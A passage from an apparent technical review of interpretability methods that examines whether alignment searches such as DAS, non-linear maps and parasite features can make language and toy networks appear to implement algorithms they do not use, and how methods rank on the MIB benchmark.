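*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how a non-linear map gets past this limit. In the example, a circuit stores the left relation and the final answer, but not the right relation. The right relation is True exactly when the left relation and the answer have the same truth value, so a map can re-express (left, answer) as (left, right).

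| | Stored: left, answer | Re-expressed: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, B) | True, True | True, True |
| Source (C, D, E, F) | False, True | False, False |
| Base, with the left relation copied from the source | False, False | False, True |

In the last row, we copy the left relation in the right-hand column and then translate back. The stored answer changes to False, as the both-equalities algorithm predicts. But the translation made this change by comparing the two relations, and the circuit only read out the stored answer.

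Something similar must happen when a non-linear map succeeds in the third layer. The map's inverse sets the activations for each combination of left and right relations so that their weighted sum gives the correct output. The high score shows that the layer still holds information about the relations, because a layer that held only the answer would score 50 per cent under any map. However, the network may already have compared the relations by that layer.

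Sutter and colleagues then varied the complexity of the map they used to search the first layer for the both-equalities algorithm. With a one-layer RevNet as the map, IIA on a trained network rose as they widened the RevNet and gave each relation more dimensions. They also tested networks saved at different points in training. On networks that still had their random starting weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent on held-out interventions in the best of five runs. Simpler maps did better as training went on.

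These untrained layers had only 16 units, and rotations should find little in layers that small. The control in the DAS paper got above chance only with enormous layers, whereas a flexible map did so here with 16 units.

### The first object as an exception

The first-object algorithm still scored about 50 per cent with the RevNet, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map also exists for this algorithm, so the problem must be finding it.

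Aligning the first object does require more of a map than aligning the left relation. When the left relation is swapped, the predicted answer depends on just two truth values, but when the first object is swapped, it depends on whether a vector from the source exactly matches the second object in the base. If the network has already compared the base's first pair, its later layers probably can't make this new comparison. The map would then have to make it, for pairs of vectors that were not in its training data.

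The failure therefore does not show that flexible maps reject wrong algorithms in general. A larger or better-trained RevNet might also succeed with the first object. On the distributive-law task, flexible maps almost erased the difference between the right algorithm and the wrong one.

### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". They tested Pythia models, which are available at many stages of training, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

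The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If the first two names are A and B, the sentence continues with either A giving something to B (the ABAB pattern) or B giving something to A (ABBA). The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Copying the variable from an ABAB sentence into the example about Juana and Kristi, which is ABBA, should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

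Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Sutter and colleagues still aligned the algorithm with models of every size by using RevNets in the middle layer, including the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. The alignment was perfect at all sizes when the models had random starting weights.

Training made the two smallest models harder to align. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models become saturated late in training, with activations that point in similar directions, making it harder for the map to extract the information it needs. A random transformer, by contrast, keeps different inputs distinct. They prove that if its weights and activations are exact real numbers, different inputs almost certainly produce different activations in every layer. The high scores for untrained models may therefore reflect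 how much of the input a random network preserves, rather than any computation of the order of the names.

Tests of the largest model at different stages of training show how the result depends on the map. The model began to get the task right only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer RevNet did much the same, apart from a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequency and mostly ignoring context. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed its performance on the task.

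### Must an alignment work on new inputs?

Sutter and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and it might not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. They therefore suggest that generalisation should play a crucial part in causal abstraction analysis. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about implementation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

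A further test on the Pythia models supports this reply. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed to generalise, and IIA on the test set was low. This could happen if the map had only learned which activations make the model output each training name, which would not help with new names. If the map had found how the model represents name order in general, it should have worked for any names the model can handle.

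Generalisation is less of a safeguard on hierarchical equality. The score of over 80 per cent on untrained networks came from held-out interventions, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their learned maps generalise to unseen test data, even though the theorem gives no reason to expect this. A map can generalise by learning a rule instead of memorising examples. If an untrained layer still encodes the four objects, the map can compute the comparisons itself and then set the activations to produce the required answer. Such a map would work on new objects even though the network had made no comparison.

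Holding out data therefore catches maps that memorise, but not maps that learn to do the task. Changing the type of input may catch some of those. New random vectors come from the same range as the training vectors, so they are a much weaker test than new names. A harder test would fit the map on objects whose numbers lie between −0.5 and 0, then test it on objects whose numbers lie between 0 and 0.5. If the network handles both ranges and the map has found the network's mechanism, the alignment should carry over. A rule that the map had learned for itself would be more likely to fail on the new range.

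### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the choice of map part of the definition. In their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of "admissible translations", or ways of re-expressing the network's variables. At least one translation in the class must turn the network into a system that the algorithm abstracts in the ordinary way, by grouping variables and ignoring details. They say rotations are enough for the trained hierarchical equality network.

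The issue has been linked to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping from physical to computational states will do, then saying that a system performs a computation is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues raises the same problem for this stricter view, because an unrestricted map can also satisfy tests based on interventions.

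The new definition excludes untrained networks because it requires the network and the algorithm to agree under every permitted intervention and when nobody intervenes. A network that guesses can't meet the second requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard also discuss three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. An untrained layer may carry information about whether w = x, but the network doesn't use it to solve hierarchical equality.

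The condition about misrepresentation affects how much weight to give a perfect score. The hand-built network treats 0.301 and 0.3 as equal. If we say it implements the both-equalities algorithm, we can call this a mistake about the first pair. A more complicated algorithm could match the network exactly by counting such pairs as equal, but then there would be no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more despite fitting slightly worse. If so, the algorithm with the highest IIA isn't always the best explanation.

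The definition doesn't resolve the main difficulty with a trained network, which is choosing the class of translations. Different classes can support different algorithms. Even the circuit that stores the left relation and the answer implements the both-equalities algorithm under one class but not under another. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the choice should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. That is reasonable, but an experimenter can't use it to determine whether a ten-layer RevNet is too flexible.

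Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes in another way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such a case in small networks trained to repeat sequences, where the direction of a vector stores a symbol and its size stores the symbol's position. If we allow any map, almost any algorithm will fit, and we have no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

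Researchers had already faced a version of this problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable, such as whether w = x, from a layer's activations. A powerful enough probe could predict that relation from the raw input, before the network had computed anything. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether changing the variable changes the answer. Sutter and colleagues show that a powerful enough alignment map causes the same problem for interventions.

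The dispute over probes produced several partial remedies. John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe can memorise. Tiago Pimentel, who also worked on the alignment theorem, and his colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length, which gives complicated probes a worse score. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled how powerful a probe should be.

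Untrained networks can provide a similar control for alignment maps. In the DAS control, small untrained networks stayed at chance. If a rotation scores 100 per cent on a trained network of that size, training probably accounts for most of the 50 points above chance. The most complex RevNet scores more than 80 per cent on an untrained network, so training can account for fewer than 20 points. Reporting scores for both trained and untrained networks would show how much of a result depends on what the network learned. But this comparison can't identify the algorithm, because two rival algorithms might both score much higher after training.

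Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the variables are encoded linearly. The Pythia results make linear maps look attractive, because their scores rise roughly as the model learns the task. The researchers admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument, and that linear maps sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy. Restricting maps to one type also doesn't keep their flexibility constant. Orthogonal matrices found nothing in small untrained networks but raised the IIA in very wide ones, so any limit on complexity must also account for layer size.

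## Can linear alignments mislead too?

A rotation can't compare two objects by itself, so limiting DAS to rotations rules out the most direct way for the search to mislead, which is learning a map that does the comparison itself. But a rotation can still mislead by mixing directions. Suppose one direction in a layer varies with the input and another affects the output, but the network never connects them. Swapping values along a mixture of the two can still change the answer.

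### A swap through an ignored direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They demonstrate it in a small network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first is "disconnected" because it does not affect the output. The second is "dormant" because changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.

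Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If we copy whatever carries the input, the output should change from 1 to 5.

| What we copy from the source | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The diagonal between the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

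For the last row, we rewrite the first two units as their sum and their difference. If we divide both by √2, this is a rotation by 45 degrees. The base has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1. We replace the sum with the source's 5 and keep the difference, which gives h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Copying the first unit, the second unit or both has no effect, but copying the diagonal direction between them works as well as copying the third unit. DAS selects directions only by their effect on the output, so it does not favor the third unit over the diagonal.

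Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier research had traced how the model passes along the order of the two names and found that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. That part has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in these activations and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 per cent means the preference disappeared on average.

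| What they copied | Feed-forward units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The results in the feed-forward column resemble those from the toy network. The direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and copying everything slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream barely depends on its ignored part. In this case, the ignored part is what three attention heads known to use the signal don't read.

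The test sentences used different names, objects, places and wording from the training sentences, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random matrices. They expect such directions in any feed-forward layer that lies between two components when one passes a signal to the other through the residual stream. Some of the layer's activations vary with the signal it receives, and others can produce a similar signal because the layer writes to the same stream.

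The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts, because an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the weights of one layer so that a model completes, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions. When they removed the ignored part of each direction, almost none of the effect remained.

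### Why an ignored direction may not be a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They begin with the tiny copying network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input, and apply the removal test to that unit. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so most of the third unit's direction lies in directions that don't affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that it should accept.

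That figure depends on the direction's length. A one-dimensional swap normally uses a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling it to length 1, the swap leaves the hidden units at 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes. This contradicts the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make the failure worse.

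But rescaling doesn't fix the test. This network has a single output, so only one direction affects it. Removing the ignored part of the diagonal leaves that same direction, so the diagonal passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's 1.8. Either way, the test can't identify the third unit in this network. GPT-2's feed-forward layer outputs 768 numbers, so different directions don't all reduce to the same one there.

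Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a genuine variable will often have a part that doesn't affect later layers, because activations vary with the input in many directions and nothing restricts this variation to the directions that later layers use. They add that the copying network can be described as computing x − x + x. In the rotated coordinates, the sum of the first two units contributes x to the output, their difference contributes −x, and the third unit contributes another x. If x is 1, replacing the first x with 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1, and replacing the last gives 1 − 1 + 5, both of which equal 5.

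Makelov and colleagues accept in a footnote that labels such as "dormant" are artificial in this example, because a rotation makes the diagonal take the role of the third unit. Setting either direction to zero makes the output 0 for every input, so deleting them doesn't distinguish them either. So the dispute over the copying network is mostly about terminology.

In GPT-2, either the feed-forward layer takes no part in the task, or it contains two signals about name order that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first explanation, partly because exact cancellation seems unlikely to be common and would have to occur in every layer of this kind. The experiment with random weights is the best evidence for their view, because training can't have put a name-order signal into random matrices.

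Wu and colleagues also object that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components contribute to the answer, and that three with an effect of this size would change it. A score of 4.2 per cent wouldn't have misled a researcher who relied on IIA. But the objection doesn't apply to the experiments on facts, where swaps along single directions did change the model's answers until the researchers removed the ignored part.

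The reply also cites hierarchical equality as a case where only swaps in rotated coordinates revealed the algorithm. PLOT later scored over 0.99 on a similar network using whole units, which makes that example less convincing.

### Parasite features

A mixture can mislead even if the network uses both of its parts. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a unit whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before, but an alignment can still make gender appear to control the verb.

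For example, let g be the gender unit and n a coordinate that controls the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. "The man next to the counter" might have g = −1 and n = −0.5, and "The woman next to the counter" g = 1 and n = −0.5. The model continues both with "is". If we copy the sum g + n from the second phrase into the first and keep the first phrase's difference g − n, the sum rises from −1.5 to 0.5. This adds 1 to each coordinate, giving g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model now continues the first phrase with "are".

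If n were −3, a rotation would fail, because it can pass on to n at most half the difference in g. Other linear maps can amplify the difference. One example is the map to the coordinates g and n − 2g, which are both −1 for the man. If we copy g = 1 from the woman and keep the second coordinate at −1, then n = −1 + 2 = 1, so the model says "are" again.

Sutter and colleagues generalise this by defining two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from those that don't. A steering direction changes the output in a predictable way when we move the activations far enough along it. An alignment has found a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, and the two directions are causally independent in the model.

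Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce such a feature if the inputs are separated widely enough compared with the variation within each group. Suppose n is −3 for every sentence, and g varies between 0.8 and 1.2 for women and between −1.2 and −0.8 for men. Swapping a man and a woman changes g by at least 1.6, and must move n by more than 3 to change the verb. Swapping two women changes g by at most 0.4, and must move n by less than 3 to leave the verb alone. Multiplying the change in g by any factor between 1.875 and 7.5 meets both conditions. They also prove a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions because rotations can't amplify.

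Strictly speaking, the gender example isn't a causal abstraction, for the same reason that an untrained network can't provide one. The false algorithm predicts "are" after "the woman", but the model outputs "is" without intervention. Comparing the algorithm's predictions with the model's ordinary outputs would reveal this mismatch, but it wouldn't expose a false algorithm that gets every ordinary input right.

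The main difference from Makelov and colleagues' illusion is that the discriminative direction may encode something the model uses for another purpose. For instance, a model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction may also be active in ordinary use, and the two directions need not be at right angles. Removing directions the model doesn't use may therefore leave a parasite intact.

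The phrase "causally independent" is central here, but Sutter and colleagues define it only informally. They think either of two conditions is generally enough. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that the directions don't interact inside the model, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, because a model may process related features separately or compensate for an interaction.

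### Verbs, carries and sentiment

Sutter and colleagues slightly extended DAS to test for parasites in real models. Their maps rotate all the activations in a layer, apply a more general linear map to two of the new coordinates, and swap one of the two. In Pythia-1b, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences better than rotations did.

The score for a swap measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the intended verb form became relative to the original one. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with the extended maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 medium, rotations scored slightly higher, at 2.53 against 2.46. A score of 2.53 means the intended form became about 13 times more likely relative to the original one, so ordinary DAS, which uses rotations, can also link gender to verb number.

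The second task is more worrying because a researcher might believe its algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units digits add up to 11, so 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change 91 to 81. An existing benchmark treats the carry as a plausible variable, and the extended maps can align it even though rotations can't.

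Three further tests suggest that this alignment is a parasite:

- Sutter and colleagues asked the same maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6 per cent. Changing the answer by 3 when a carry changes makes no arithmetical sense, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the carry in this way.
- They moved prompts to many different points in the two-coordinate space and recorded the outputs. For a genuine feature, the number of the subject, each group of prompts already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. For the carry, both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change, separated along one diagonal, while the regions for adding and subtracting 10 lay along the other.
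- They deleted the two coordinates. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent (± 0.13) after deleting random pairs of directions.

The last result shows that the model hardly needs these coordinates, but it may still use them. The drop is more than twice the spread of the random trials, and Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing parts. The carry and the tens digit are also closely related in the data, so their first condition for independence doesn't help here. They add that the model may still represent the carry non-linearly.

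A sentiment task shows how easily such links arise. Llama judged sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The extended maps made its judgement depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, so that the intended label became 37 times more likely relative to the other label. The training and test sentences shared no nouns or adjectives.

When simple maps fail, Sutter and colleagues favour more expressive ones, along with careful checks for parasites. They don't recommend going back to rotations, because a model may represent a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate.

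### More than one right explanation

A good score can support a false explanation, and it can also support several explanations of the same network. According to Sun and Toneva, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many. This affects both methods that propose an algorithm and then look for it, like DAS, and methods that isolate a circuit and then interpret it.

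The last step of hierarchical equality is a small example. Let p be 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise, and let q be the same for the second pair. Two hidden units can compute h₁ = ReLU(1 − p − q) and h₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1), and the network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| First pair | Second pair | h₁ | h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Unequal | 1 | 0 | True |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 1 | True |
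| Equal | Unequal | 0 | 0 | False |
| Unequal | Equal | 0 | 0 | False |

In one account of this layer, h₁ stores "neither pair is equal", h₂ stores "both pairs are equal", and the network then checks whether either is true. Copying either unit from any source always has the predicted effect. In another account, the layer already holds the answer in the sum h₁ + h₂. If we copy that sum and leave the difference between the units unchanged, the network always gives the source's answer. Both accounts pass every swap test, although the first has two variables and the second has one.

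The two accounts are consistent because the second merges the two variables of the first into one. Explanations at different levels of detail can both be true. Sun and Toneva tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction for a related reason. They found that trying to define when two algorithms are the same without fixing a level leads to absurd results.

This answer doesn't make every account acceptable. The both-equalities algorithm fails on the layer in the table because the last two rows have identical activations. Copying the left relation from the fourth row into the third should make both pairs unequal and the answer True, but the copied values are the same as the originals, so no map can make the algorithm fit. The answer doesn't make parasites acceptable either. Sutter and colleagues point out that an alignment can be a parasite even when it is the only one that fits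 an algorithm to a network.

### Controls for hierarchical equality

None of the hierarchical equality studies described so far checked for ignored directions or parasites, so we can only infer from other networks how well those checks would work on this task.

| Possible failure | Control that should expose it | Tried on hierarchical equality? |
|---|---|---|
| The swap relies on a direction that the next layer ignores | Remove the ignored part and repeat the swap | No |
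| The swap links unrelated directions | Try to align a deliberately false algorithm, and delete the subspace | No |
| A different algorithm fits equally well | Test rivals on swaps where their predictions differ | In part, with three algorithms, two of them compatible |
| The subspace holds the objects instead of their relation | Try to swap one object within the subspace | Yes, with scores at chance |
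| The map has memorised its training objects | Score it on new objects | Yes for new vectors from the same range, but not for a different range |

Ignored directions are probably less of a problem here than in GPT-2. These networks have no residual stream, so no signal can bypass a layer. In the 16-unit network, the first hidden layer feeds another 16 units, which almost certainly respond at least weakly to every direction. The third layer feeds only two outputs, so at least 14 of its 16 dimensions have no effect on them, but no rotation can pass all the tests in that layer anyway.

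A deliberately false algorithm has to get ordinary inputs right, or it would fail before anyone intervened. One that does so stores whether the first number in w is positive, then gives the correct answer if the stored value agrees with w and the wrong answer otherwise. Without interventions the two always agree, so the algorithm makes no mistakes. But it predicts that copying the stored value from a source with the opposite sign will reverse the answer, which is implausible behavior for a network.

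A simple parasite would score about 75 per cent on this algorithm. Suppose the layer has one coordinate for the sign and another for the left relation, and the alignment links them. Changing the sign then pushes the left relation towards "equal" if the new sign is positive and towards "unequal" if it is negative. Half of all swaps leave the sign as it was, and these succeed because nothing changes. In the other half, the answer should reverse, but it does so only if the left relation didn't already have the value it is pushed towards. That happens half the time, so the total is 50 + 25 = 75 per cent.

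A parasite this simple can't easily explain the original DAS scores of 93 per cent or more in the first layer, which were obtained with two or more dimensions per relation. A subspace with more dimensions might allow a more elaborate parasite, and testing this would require running the false algorithm at the same sizes.

A parasite could also start from a direction that separates equal first pairs from unequal ones. The layer would then contain the result of the comparison, but the alignment would be wrong about which part of the layer the network uses. Deleting the subspace, by fixing it at its average value, could expose this. If the network relies on the subspace for the left relation, accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent. The test would have to use alignments with only one or two dimensions, because deleting half of a layer would damage almost any network. It would also miss cases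 like the copying network, where deleting the diagonal does as much harm as deleting the third unit.

The choice of swaps matters more than their number when testing rival algorithms. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) propose a systematic way to choose them. They run an intervention on which at least two candidate algorithms disagree, discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeat until no permitted intervention can distinguish those that remain. On images of coloured three-digit numbers, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

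For hierarchical equality, the first candidates to add would be the variables "neither pair is equal" and "both pairs are equal" from the small example above. They might describe the second layer, where the both-equalities algorithm scored only 0.57 with 16 units. Copying the left relation from (A, B, C, C) into (A, A, B, C) would distinguish them from the both-equalities algorithm, because the answer should change to True only under that algorithm.

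Khanzadeh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the true algorithm is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could certify a wrong account of the effect of intervening on that unit. Twenty additional random interventions refuted 69 per cent of those certificates, so random interventions are worth running alongside the chosen ones, even though they miss some errors.

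Testing on held-out objects would do little to detect mixed directions. The GPT-2 illusion and the sentiment parasite both worked on words not used in the search. Testing on a different range of numbers might not detect a mixed direction either, because both of its parts belong to the network.

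## Do results on the toy task carry over to large language models?

A method that works on hierarchical equality might take too much compute to run on a large language model, do worse there than other methods, or give a high score to an algorithm the model doesn't use. Researchers have largely solved the compute problem for cases where they have a hypothesis about one place in the model. The evidence on how methods rank is mixed, and researchers have few ways to check whether a method's answers are true.

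### What it costs to run DAS on a language model

DAS learns a matrix whose number of entries is the square of the number of activations it rotates. A layer of 16 units needs 256 entries. BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, has 768 activations at each token position, so rotating one position takes about 590,000 entries. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues estimated that rotating all the positions in a layer together would take about 15.4 billion, which they called intractable. That estimate seems to have a misplaced decimal point, since BERT-base accepts up to 512 tokens and the square of 512 × 768 is about 154.6 billion.

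They got round this by rotating a single position, the special token at the start of the input from which BERT takes its final answer. They also suggested storing only the directions that the experiment swaps. For a variable with two dimensions in a layer of 512, this takes 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. Chang and colleagues write such a swap as

h* = h(b) + W Wᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

The columns of W are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives the difference between the source and the base along each direction, and multiplying by W turns those differences back into changes to the units. In the small network for logical AND, W has a single column, (0.94, 0.34). The hidden values for the source (1, 1) and the base (0, 1) differ by exactly this vector. Adding it to the base's hidden values gives (0.60, 1.28), the same result as rotating,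 swapping and rotating back.

The remaining problem is the search over layers, token positions and the number of dimensions to give each variable. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues removed the need to search over dimensions with Boundless DAS, which learns their number while it learns the rotation. They used it on Alpaca, a model with seven billion parameters. HyperDAS, a variant from 2025, trains a second network to choose the token positions.

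PLOT can help with the choice of layer. Chang and colleagues tried it on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per position. They looked for two variables at the last position of multiple-choice questions. Full DAS took about eight and a half hours. When they used PLOT to choose the layers and learned DAS rotations only there, the search took 25 minutes, about a twentieth of the time, and the average IIA fell only from 0.896 to 0.875.

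DAS is therefore practical on models with billions of parameters when researchers know roughly where to look. It could still miss a variable spread over several positions, because each of these rotations covers only one position.

### Do the same methods come out on top?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on four tasks:

- completing a sentence with the right name, as in the example with Juana and Kristi
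- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object
- answering multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren

The researchers used GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, the largest of which has eight billion parameters. For methods that look for variables, they added a set of prompts about cities. In all tests of these methods, they kept only the inputs that the model answered correctly.

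The algorithm for the multiple-choice questions has two variables, the position of the right answer and its letter. Suppose the base question has options labeled A to D, and the source question has options labeled W to Z, with the right answer second. Copying the position from source to base should make the model answer B, while copying the letter should make it answer X.

Most of the methods learn which ready-made features to swap. These can be a layer's own units, PCA directions, or sparse autoencoder features. DAS instead learns the directions themselves. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues copied the whole state at the chosen position. The table gives some of the IIA scores as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

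| Variable and model | DAS | Units | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's position, colour questions, Gemma | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 55 (74) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Answer's position, science questions, Gemma | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Answer's letter, colour questions, Gemma | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 63 (79) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
| City's country, Gemma | 57 (67) | 50 (64) | 51 (62) | 48 (56) | 49 (57) |
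| Carry in addition, Gemma | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
| Carry in addition, Llama | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 47 (61) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS usually has the highest average, which matches the original finding on hierarchical equality that rotated directions did better than single units. The exception is the carry, which no method found convincingly. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units overall. The toy experiments couldn't have shown this because they didn't include sparse autoencoders.

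The comparison favours DAS, because DAS trains its directions on the same measure used to rank the methods. Mueller and colleagues similarly call its lead unsurprising because only DAS uses the proposed algorithm to build its features. The best-layer scores can also overstate how well a method works. For the answer's letter, copying the whole state scores 100 in Gemma's best layer, probably because the state there already contains the answer and little else that affects the output.

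The PLOT experiments allow a more direct comparison because Chang and colleagues ran the same methods on tasks of increasing size. Their multiple-choice task is the MIB task with colour questions.

| Average IIA | Hierarchical equality | Binary addition | Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage, whole units | 0.993 | 0.767 | 0.596 |
| PLOT, one stage, PCA | – | 0.900 | 0.838 |
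| PLOT, two stages, PCA | – | 0.936 | 0.861 |
| Guided DAS | – | 0.991 | 0.875 |
| Full DAS | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.896 |

On Gemma, one-stage PLOT with whole units scored 30 points below full DAS, and its score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The toy task was therefore misleading about how well whole units would do. Searching in two stages raised their score to 0.833, so much of the shortfall came from matching units across all 26 layers at once.

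The best version of PLOT that trains no rotation came within 3.5 points of full DAS on average, but the two methods differed widely on individual variables. PLOT scored lower for the answer's position (0.764 against 0.922 for DAS) and higher for the answer's letter (0.958 against 0.870). Hierarchical equality couldn't have shown that the better method depends on the variable, because its two relations are equally hard to find.

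PLOT's speed also looks less impressive here. Learning which PCA directions to swap averaged 0.857 and took 15 minutes, while PLOT with PCA averaged 0.861 and took 68 minutes. On the toy task, Chang and colleagues compared PLOT's speed only with DAS's.

Scores for the same method can also differ between studies. In MIB, DAS reaches 96 per cent for the position and 100 per cent for the letter in Gemma's best layers. Chang and colleagues, who chose the layer on separate data before testing, got 92 and 87 per cent. So a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

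### Does a known answer help to predict the ranking?

Mueller and colleagues also compared methods for finding circuits, and in this comparison they could include a network whose circuit they knew. Following InterpBench, they trained a transformer to complete sentences with the right name through a circuit they had chosen. A method's score on this network is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

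Nobody knows the full circuit in the ordinary models, so their score measures how much the behaviour of circuits of different sizes differs from the whole model's. A score of 0 is best. The table shows the scores of four methods and a random ranking on the sentence task.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen (lower is better) | Llama (lower is better) |
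|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Estimate the effect from gradients, using average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Estimate it in several smaller steps, using swapped activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Compare what one part writes with what the next part reads | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

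The method that did best on the known circuit also did very well on the ordinary models, but the rest of that ranking was a poor guide. Swapping each connection in turn did worse than random on the known circuit but best on GPT-2. Comparing what parts write and read did fairly well on the known circuit but worse than random on Llama.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scores, which measure different things. Mueller and colleagues also ran the one-at-a-time swaps on fewer examples because the swaps are slow. Even so, how methods rank on one network with a known answer does not reliably predict how they will rank on others.

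### The same perfect score with a different meaning

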